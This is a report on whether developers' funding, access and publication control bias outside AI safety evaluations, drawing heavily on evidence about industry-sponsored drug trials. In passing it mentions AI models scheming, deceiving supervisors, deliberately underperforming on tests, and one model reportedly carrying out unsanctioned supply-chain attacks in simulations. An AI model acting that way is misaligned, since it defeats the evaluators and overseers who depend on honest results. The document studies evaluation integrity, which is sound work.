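# Does developer involvement bias external AI safety evaluations, and which safeguards work?

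## What outside AI evaluators do and what developers give them

An AI safety evaluation is a test or review of what harm an AI system could do, or of how well its developer guards against that harm. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model could break into a company's network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Others measure propensity, or what the model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. Evaluators also test safeguards (the training and filters that should make a model refuse dangerous requests) and check developers' written arguments that a model is safe to release. The companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work themselves. External evaluations are led by people the developer does not employ.

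An evaluation can be external without being independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and that their institution be able to keep operating. An external evaluator can be free to publish and still depend on access that a company could withdraw.

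The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, lists three uses for outside evaluators. Outsiders can check the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them. They can use different methods to see whether the safety conclusion still holds. They can also provide expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens, but that work is mostly help and not much of a check. Readers who see an outsider named in a developer's safety documentation therefore can't conclude much until they know what that outsider was brought in to do.

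### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK government's evaluation institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from those companies. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model, so free tokens are a useful gift in kind.

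Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models scheme (pursue a goal covertly while appearing to comply), takes the opposite approach to payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a general policy of asking clients for fair market pay. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, refuses side grants and investments from organizations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company under test. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Apollo Research (2026) announced outside investors and a separate team building monitoring software for AI agents, whose priority customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Apollo could therefore end up evaluating a developer that also buys its software. It has reserved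 board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

It isn't obvious which of these arrangements is less likely to bias an evaluation. A paid evaluator can lose a client, and even one funded by donations can lose access to a developer's models. Access is probably harder to replace than money, since many donors can give money but only the developer can provide early access to its own model.

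Government evaluators are in a stronger position. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It still relies on companies for access to models before release, but it has published results unwelcome to them. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other software depends on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That report is evidence that companies don't fully control what AISI publishes, but it doesn't rule out that AISI softened or dropped other findings.

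The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Public funding does not make an evaluator fully independent, though. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released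 it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What developers supply

The most important thing developers give evaluators is access to the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, who send text to the model and read its replies. A few get early or privileged access. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, this special access has typically meant testing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API (an interface that one program uses to send requests to another).

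To answer some questions, evaluators need a version of the model that the public never gets. If a model refuses to write an attack program, evaluators learn that the safeguard held that time, but not whether the model could have written the program. For this reason developers often give the US center models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST notes. Evaluators also need the raw reasoning text, the intermediate steps that current models write before they answer, which developers commonly hide or summarize for customers. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, and the reasoning text is one of the few places where an evaluator might see the difference. Brundage and colleagues found that only a small number of collaborations, with government institutes, had tried giving access this deep.

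Developers also give evaluators computing credits. An agent that works on a hacking problem for many hours uses a great many tokens, and it may succeed late in a run that a test with a smaller budget would have cut off. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). For an evaluator without AISI's resources, the result can depend partly on how many credits the developer provides.

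Datasets, tools and staff time matter most when an evaluation covers the developer as well as the model. To judge whether a company would notice its AI agents misbehaving, an evaluator needs things like agent logs, incident reports, the monitoring software and conversations with the people who run it. Charnock and colleagues list all of these as possible forms of access. Even rerunning a developer's published test can require the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges are often hard to supply.

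Evaluators given this access must keep some information secret, which gives the developer some say over what they may publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. Some secrecy is reasonable because stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a leaked description of how to defeat a safeguard could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", but the developer decides what is necessary. Brundage and colleagues found that the contracts are custom-made and mostly confidential, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses non-public information.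 The developer also largely decides whether the work happens at all. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

Evaluators can do without some of what developers give them. Anyone can buy ordinary access once a model is on sale, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public. But neither route provides access before release, a version of a closed model without safeguards, or a view of the developer's internal practices. Adan and colleagues offer some evidence that this kind of dependence matters. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that control over an evaluation's design never gave more than partial independence without control over the computing, data, funding and model access behind it. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks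 and translated test data, but the documents record no instance of Kenya running the models. The sample is small, Adan and colleagues coded the projects themselves from documents, and the infrastructure often belonged to someone other than the developers being tested. Still, a team that cannot rerun a test will have difficulty checking a disputed result.

### Who funds frontier evaluations

The 2026 mapping study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives the best overview of the funding. It examined 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks, and traced every evaluation cited there to the organization that performed it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, so at most about 166 were done by outsiders. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases a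 developer funds an organization that helps evaluate it. Funding for the outside work comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than if it had been allocated at random.

The study covers only what people disclose. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed, and an evaluation that a developer commissioned and then left out of the card would not appear in the map. That is the most serious gap for a question about bias. The map also omits outside work that no system card cites. Outside work is plentiful. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a separate mapping study on subjects such as fairness, privacy and environmental impact, drew on 248 third-party sources.

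Labeling each evaluator with a single funding source can also hide other layers of funding. For example, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including the hacking exercises in Cybench, that the British and American government institutes then used to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These funding links show where a financial interest could influence a finding, but not that it did.

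### Bias, error and incompleteness

Bias here means a systematic shift of findings in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a model would succeed at 40% of a set of hacking tasks when tested at its best. If one team measures 37% and another 44%, the errors are random, and averaging more runs reduces them. But if every team has only enough credits for short runs and the results cluster around 25%, they are biased, and more short runs would only make everyone more confident in the wrong number.

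An evaluation that tests hacking and not biology is incomplete, but not necessarily biased, because everything it reports can be accurate. Incompleteness becomes bias when the gaps depend on what the missing tests would have shown. If a developer invites outsiders to test biology only when its internal results look reassuring, the public sees a series of accurate, reassuring reports and draws a false conclusion from them.

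The direction of bias can vary. Developers may want their models to look safe, but they may also benefit when a model looks dangerously capable, because customers and investors may like capable models. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have used somewhat alarming results to their advantage, through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. Readers of an evaluation therefore have to ask which result the developer would have preferred, which may differ between a hacking test and a test of honesty.

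Developer involvement can also improve findings, because more access leaves evaluators with fewer gaps and less guesswork. An evaluation with heavy developer involvement might be both better informed and more biased than one done from outside, and a reader would have trouble telling which effect is larger.

### Six channels of influence

An interested party can shift a finding by at least six routes. The examples below are hypothetical.

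| Channel | What the developer can influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Who does the work | A developer invites back the firm that wrote a mild report and drops the one that wrote a harsh report. |
| Scope | Which models, systems and risks the evaluation covers | The contract covers the public chatbot and leaves out a stronger model that only staff use. |
| Test design | Tasks, points of comparison, effort to draw out abilities, and scoring | The evaluator adopts the developer's scoring rule, which counts a nearly complete attack as a failure. |
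| Supply of access and data | What the evaluator can see and run | The evaluator gets a model that still refuses dangerous requests, and so never sees its best attempt. |
| Working relationships | Familiarity, and hopes of future access, contracts or jobs | An evaluator who hopes to test the next model early writes "some concern" where the logs support "serious concern". |
| Control of publication | Whether, when and in what words findings appear | A developer with a right to remove trade secrets from the report uses it to remove a failure rate. |

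*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports disclose a similar list of items: who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. Disclosure works better for some channels of developer influence than for others. Evaluators can state their scope and mark redactions, but their report is unlikely to show that the developer passed over a tougher evaluator, and they may not realize that they softened a sentence in the hope of future access. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, argue that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody censors them.

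### The ideal experiment

In principle one could measure all this directly. Freeze one unreleased model and recruit, say, twenty evaluation teams of similar skill. Toss a coin for each. Teams that get heads work under ordinary terms: the developer negotiates the scope, supplies the credits, answers questions and reviews the draft. Teams that get tails receive the same model, the same documents and the same credits from a neutral custodian, set their own scope, and publish without review. If $\bar{Y}_1$ is the average finding with developer involvement (an estimated success rate on dangerous tasks, for instance) and $\bar{Y}_0$ the average without it, then

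$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0$$

estimates the shift that involvement causes. Random assignment keeps the developer from steering friendly teams into one group. Equal access matters just as much, because otherwise the comparison would mix up influence with information. It would help to plant a known flaw in the model as well, since a gap between the groups does not reveal which of them is closer to the truth. To find out which channel did the work, one would have to vary the terms one at a time, with many more teams.

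Nobody appears to have run anything like this. A developer would have to hand an unreleased model to a custodian and give up any influence over the results. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and it seems hard to get twenty of them to work on one model before the next one replaces it.

Comparing existing evaluations done with and without developer involvement does not isolate its effect, as METR's record shows. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. The twelve labeled "Partnership" all concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, while the three labeled "No company involvement" all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Because no model appears in both groups, any difference in the findings could come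 from involvement, or just as easily from the models, their release terms or the access METR had.

The remaining option is to reason from cases. Medicine has run enough drug trials for researchers to compare those paid for by manufacturers with those paid for by others, and in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists randomly varied who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. AI evaluation has no measurements of that quality, but a few episodes are documented well enough in public to show which channels of influence were open and what the evaluators did about them. How far an estimate from medicine or pollution control applies to AI depends on whether the same channel is at work. For example, a developer that picks a weak baseline for its model fairly closely resembles a drug company that picks a weak rival drug for its trial, but giving a nonprofit free tokens has no such obvious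 counterpart.

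## Drug trials: how much sponsorship shifts results, and how

In a randomized drug trial, doctors assign patients by chance to a new drug or a comparator, such as an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), and then see which group does better. The company that makes the new drug often pays for the trial, and its employees may also design it, analyze the data and help write the paper. Governments, charities and universities pay for trials too. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

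### The size of the gap

The usual reference on this question is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Lundh's team pooled 75 papers, each of which had already compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

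The team's main statistic is the risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. The ratio was 1.27 for favorable efficacy results, meaning results in which the sponsor's product works well. If 50 of 100 studies without industry sponsorship have favorable results, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies do ($50 \times 1.27 = 63.5$), with a 95% confidence interval of about 59 to 69. If sponsorship caused that whole gap, roughly one in five of the favorable sponsored results would have been unfavorable under other funding. The ratio is an average and can't hold in every field. For example, if 90 of 100 independent studies are already favorable, a 27% increase would bring the total above 100.

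| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Lundh and colleagues describe the harms results as similar in sponsored and non-sponsored studies, but four papers are too few to establish that. The confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favorable results in sponsored studies to almost three times as many, so sponsorship may or may not make drugs look much safer than they are.

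The ratio for agreement is 0.83, so the written conclusions of sponsored studies match their own results less often than those of independent studies. If conclusions and results agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. Researchers call the mismatch "spin" when the conclusion is more favorable than the data, and it can mislead a reader even if every number in the paper is correct.

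Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong, since the team itself graded the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. The association between sponsorship and good results is hard to doubt, but it would appear even without bias if companies sponsored better products.

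### Why standard checks miss it

Reviewers of medical evidence use a standard tool to judge a trial's "risk of bias". They check whether treatments were assigned at random, whether staff could foresee the next patient's assignment, and whether blinding kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. They also check how many patients dropped out and whether the researchers left out outcomes they had planned to report.

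The Cochrane team found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these checks, and sponsored studies had adequate blinding more often (a risk ratio of 1.25). Sponsored studies still had more favorable results, so the team concluded that there is an industry bias which standard assessments can't explain.

The likely reason is that the tool mostly tests whether researchers answered a trial's question correctly, and a company can gain a lot by choosing the question. Lundh gave ScienceNordic two examples: a company can test its new drug against an older one that doctors no longer use as standard treatment, or against a rival at too low a dose. Researchers could run either trial with perfect randomization and blinding, and a reviewer would have no reason to mark it down. The tool is also poor at detecting missing trials, since reviewers apply it to the trials they have.

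Some reviewers, including Bero, wanted to add funding source to the tool as a standard item. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, objected that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run industry trials. This is accurate and fits the result on blinding, but skilled professionals can also run an otherwise excellent trial that gives the comparator drug at the wrong dose. A funding item would be crude because it would mark down good and bad sponsored trials alike, but it might still be useful to a reader who cannot see the choices behind the design.

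### Do companies simply test better drugs?

Sponsored trials might have better results even without bias. Companies know their products well and may drop the weak ones early, so the drugs that reach a sponsored trial may be better than average. Companies can also afford larger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit.

Some evidence suggests that trial size doesn't explain why industry-funded trials get more favorable results. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept 319 that compared active treatments directly and had at least 100 participants. The industry-funded trials were larger, but sample size did not predict a favorable result for the experimental treatment. Industry funding did, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 60% of the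 other trials were favorable (odds of 1.5 to 1), that ratio would mean about 81% of the industry-funded trials were (odds of 4.2 to 1). Size could still matter among trials with fewer than 100 participants, which the study excluded.

Sponsors' drugs may get more favorable results because they are better, and this explanation is harder to rule out. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary of an earlier version of the Cochrane review, reports that favorable conclusions about a drug were 5.9 times as likely when its manufacturer paid as when the comparator's manufacturer paid. This suggests that quality didn't decide the outcome, since if it had, it shouldn't matter much which company paid. However, the two companies may have funded different comparisons, each choosing those it expected to favor its own drug.

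Different funders often test the same pair of drugs, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared results within each pair. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half funded trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, so the drugs themselves can't explain the gap.

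Three trials are too few to settle anything, so Oostrom did the same for every available double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics, starting from two large earlier reviews. The main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 "arms", or groups of patients on a given treatment. An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author or supplied the data, or if the authors declared a conflict of interest involving that company.

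Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against placebo show how the comparison works. When paroxetine's maker was involved, an average of 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, meaning their depression score fell by at least half, against 31% on placebo. That is an advantage of 16 percentage points. When the maker was not involved, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. The placebo response needs to be subtracted because patients in the sponsored trials improved more on both the drug and the placebo.

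Oostrom combined all the match-ups in one regression:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + X_{ij}\gamma + G_{d(i),p(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how well the drug in arm $i$ of trial $j$ did relative to placebo, or to the least effective drug if there was no placebo. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if that drug's maker was involved and 0 otherwise. $X_{ij}$ adjusts for the year of publication and the rating scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The term $G_{d(i),p(j)}$ gives every drug its own baseline in every pairing, so $\beta$ reflects only differences between trials of the same drug against the same comparator.

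A drug's relative efficacy was an estimated 0.17 standard deviations higher when its own maker was involved ($\beta$, 95% interval about 0.07 to 0.27). The sample average was 0.35, so the drug looked about 49% more effective. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial, where the average likelihood was 39%.

The figure shrinks somewhat under other assumptions. Companies tend to test their drugs early, and drugs win approval partly through lucky early results that later trials fail to repeat. Adjusting for time since approval reduces the effect to about 0.14. Giving more weight to trials with more patients reduces it to 0.10, about a third of average efficacy in that analysis, which suggests that the effect is smaller in large trials.

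Oostrom's data also show that companies choose to fund trials of more effective drugs, so some of the gap in the Cochrane review probably reflects real quality. But companies also choose weaker comparison treatments. For a given drug, these were 0.13 standard deviations less effective in sponsored trials than in other trials. The 49% figure excludes both effects because it compares only trials that tested the same treatments against each other. It therefore leaves out whatever companies gain from choosing weaker comparison treatments, and the full advantage from sponsorship could be larger.

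Trials that set one company against another are probably the wrong comparison for outside evaluation of AI, and they make up a good part of Oostrom's sample. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored arm. Many of the others compared a drug whose maker was paying with a drug whose maker was not. When Oostrom used only pairings of this kind, the sponsorship effect was 83% of average efficacy, since the two companies had opposing interests. In pairings that included at least one trial without any sponsor, it was 39%. The lower figure is closer to the effect of involving a developer instead of leaving the evaluation to a disinterested party.

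Much of the sponsorship effect seems to come from which trials companies publish, though the share depends on assumptions about unseen trials. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding each of them once cut the effect by 20%. If each stands for four such trials, the cut is about 50%. If the total number of trials is four times the whole sample, and the missing ones resemble the 77, the cut is about 90%. Oostrom treats these as rough estimates, but the effect also fell after journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which is consistent with selective publication.

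Differences in trial design that Oostrom could observe, such as length, dose and the patients' age and severity of illness, accounted for only 4% of the effect. The interval around that estimate runs from −38% to 45%, so the true share could be much larger. A company can also favor its drug through design features that the dataset doesn't record.

### How trial design can favor a drug

Trials of antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia, provide good examples of such features. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. They replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses, and asked two physicians who didn't know the sponsors to score which drug each abstract favored. The abstracts favored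 the sponsor's drug in 27 of 30 cases, including 19 of the 21 that had gone through peer review.

The effect is a bit less dramatic than these numbers suggest, because the physicians used a six-point scale with no neutral score. An abstract describing two drugs as about equal still counted for the sponsor if its drug had some minor advantage. More strikingly, trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them. Drug quality can't explain this unless the trials were measuring different things, which some of them probably were.

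Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for choices that could have tilted the result.

One such choice is the comparator. A company can select a treatment that it expects to beat, or avoid competitors' products altogether. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* covered 577 trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials. In 67% of them, every treatment tested belonged to a single company. Of the 182 industry-funded trials that Flacco and colleagues examined, only three were paid for jointly by two companies to compare their own competing drugs. More joint trials would be useful because each company would have a reason to check how the other treated its drug.

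Even when a trial includes a strong rival drug, the sponsor can make the rival look worse by setting its dose too high, which adds side effects, or too low, which makes it less effective. Studies in the mid-1990s indicated that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses brought more extrapyramidal side effects (movement problems such as tremor and stiffness) without working any better. Yet Heres and colleagues found that several trials by competitors allowed up to 12 mg, or set a minimum of 4 mg, so doctors could not go lower when a patient had side effects. Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg.

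How quickly doctors raise the dose can also matter. They have to increase some of these drugs gradually and can start others at full strength. In a short trial, a drug that needs a gradual increase may spend much of the time below its working dose, but raising it faster may cause side effects. No schedule is obviously neutral, so this kind of bias is hard to prove.

Patient selection can favor a newer drug without anyone intending it. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer antipsychotics were compared with it, so some patients had already tried it without success. If such patients enter the trial, the risperidone group includes people already known not to respond to risperidone, while the group on the new drug has no equivalent disadvantage. The trial reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded such patients. Some trials also continued into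 a second phase with only the patients who had responded in the first, which makes the later results look better than they would for patients in general.

Sponsors also choose which outcome to measure. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company whose drug is known to cause little weight gain. If the company compares weight gain on its drug with weight gain on a drug notorious for causing it, its own drug will almost certainly do better. The result would be true, but doctors would learn little from it, and it could easily become a headline about which drug is better. Researchers can also choose how to handle patients who drop out. They can analyze only the patients who remain, or carry forward each dropout's last score as if it were final. In one trial, carrying scores forward showed no significant difference between the drugs, but the report gave detailed results for the remaining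 patients and presented those as a significant outcome.

Non-inferiority trials aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and researchers choose in advance the margin by which it can be worse. In two of the trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, the new drug needed only slightly more than 60% of the established drug's effect on symptoms to count as non-inferior.

Suppose, for example, that the established drug is known to lower the average symptom score by exactly 20 points. With a threshold of 60%, a new drug passes if the whole 95% interval for its effect lies above 12 points. If the trial finds a drop of 15 points, with an interval of 12.5 to 17.5, the new drug passes and the company can announce that it is non-inferior. But the entire interval is also below 20, so the same data show quite clearly that the new drug is worse. If the researchers had set the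 threshold at 80%, or 16 points, the drug would have failed.

Non-inferiority trials usually succeed. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials with non-inferiority or equivalence designs had favorable results. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that 82% of 88 heart-medicine trials claimed non-inferiority, and companies had sponsored most of those trials. A high success rate doesn't by itself show bias, because researchers tend to use this design when they already expect two treatments to perform similarly. Still, when almost every trial passes, readers learn little from another pass, which is a reason to check the margin before the result.

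Heres and colleagues describe most of the problems as subtle and say there is no proof that these choices changed any result. Only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show that. They also note that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which were very small. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group.

These examples may seem at odds with Oostrom's finding that design explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, partly because the two analyses cover different design choices. Oostrom compared trials with the same comparator drug, which excludes the choice of comparator, and measured dose by its starting or minimum level, which would miss a rival drug's dose being capped or pushed too high. Most of the trials in the sample were also of antidepressants. I think that design choices can clearly tilt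 a trial, but that nobody has a good estimate of how much they do so on average.

Several of these problems have easy remedies, at least in principle. Heres and colleagues suggest that a sponsor ask the rival company to recommend the dose and schedule for its own drug, since the manufacturer knows it best. Outside experts could instead set the dose and be named in the trial report. Regulators could also review the plan before the trial starts and correct obvious flaws. The sponsor could still pay for the trial in each case. Similarly, an AI evaluation could let someone with a stake in a baseline's success set it up.

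### Fields with no clear effect, and mixed funding

Some studies find no sponsorship effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* compared the size of treatment effects in cardiovascular trials with and without industry involvement and found a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. But 88% of the trials had industry funding, and the researchers acknowledge that the remaining 12% may have been too few to reveal a difference. They also compared effect sizes, whereas an earlier review found that industry-funded cardiovascular trials were markedly more likely to have positive results, a measure that trial size and choice of design can influence.

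Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, studied 23 cancer drug trials with 21,437 patients. Industry-funded trials were more likely to lack a justification for using a non-inferiority design, but no more likely to succeed. All 23 trials measured survival, which is much harder to bias than a psychiatrist's rating of symptoms. That could be why funding had no visible effect on success, although 23 trials is a small sample. Oostrom's result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant either. It was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for antidepressants, but the antipsychotic sample was small and the two figures are not reliably different.

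One exception comes from animal research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. But the written conclusions favored the statin in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship, compared with 21 of 28 without. This difference could be due to chance, since the interval around the risk ratio of 1.26 just includes 1. If the difference is real, a sponsor's influence can appear in a study's conclusions without appearing in its data, and checking the data alone would miss it.

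These exceptions make it unwise to apply a single figure from medicine to another field. The effect of sponsorship looks strongest where companies can choose the outcomes, the comparison drugs and which trials to publish, and where measurements involve judgment. This pattern appears across a handful of studies, but no one has tested it directly.

Mixed funding is closer to the situation of many AI evaluators, who may have their own money but rely on a developer for access or computing credits. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered drug trials. Results were favorable in 85% of trials with an industry sponsor and 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among trials with a nonprofit sponsor, the share was 85% if industry also contributed and 62% if it didn't. These percentages aren't adjusted for other differences between the trials,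 and companies may have chosen to support the nonprofit trials that were most likely to succeed.

More recent data point to some difference between full and partial industry funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials among the most cited of those years. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 91% when at least one author worked for industry and 79% when none did. It was 93% when only industry employees had analyzed the data and 87% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance.

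The same trials provide weak evidence on whether openness works as a safeguard. Trials with a publicly available protocol (the detailed trial plan) favored the sponsor 90% of the time, compared with 84% for those without one. The difference could be due to chance, and these highly cited trials are an unusual group because failed drugs rarely attract many citations. Still, the results show no sign that publishing the protocol made favorable results less common. A public protocol does at least let readers see which comparator and dose the company chose.

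## Antidepressant trials: withheld results and what registration changed

Oostrom's estimates suggest that missing trials explain much of the sponsorship effect, but they depend on guesses about how many trials are missing. A firmer answer requires a complete list of the trials behind a set of drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, has a nearly complete list. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, and must file in advance exactly how they will collect and analyze the data. When they apply for approval, they must report the results of those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze. A company therefore can't easily hide a failed trial from the FDA, though it may be able to hide one from doctors.

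### What the regulator's files showed

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with medical journals. It covered 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, with 12,564 patients in total. For each trial, the researchers recorded whether the FDA judged that the drug had beaten placebo on the primary outcome, the measure the company had named in advance as the main test. They then looked for a matching journal article and, if they couldn't find one, asked the company, eventually by certified letter.

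| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The questionable group includes trials that missed their primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, only three were reported in journals as not positive.

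The 11 recast trials are examples of outcome switching. In each, the drug did not beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on the primary outcome, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the primary result, and the other two included it but gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them. Oostrom found that, among sponsored arms, a drug that did one standard deviation better was about 15 percentage points more likely to be in a published trial. Among unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance. If journals' dislike of dull results were the main cause, the pattern should be similar in both groups, so the companies' own decisions probably mattered more.

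Turner and colleagues' count of unpublished trials may include a few that were published, because they excluded articles covering several trials. They also looked only at efficacy and only at industry-sponsored trials, so their study measures how selectively those trials reached the public but can't show whether independent researchers would have been less selective.

### How accurate articles can mislead

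Of the 74 trials, 38 (51%) were positive. Leaving out the 23 that had no journal article raises the positive share to 73% (37 of 51), even if every published article is accurate. But the articles also presented 11 of the 14 remaining trials that were not positive as positive, so a doctor reading the journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%).

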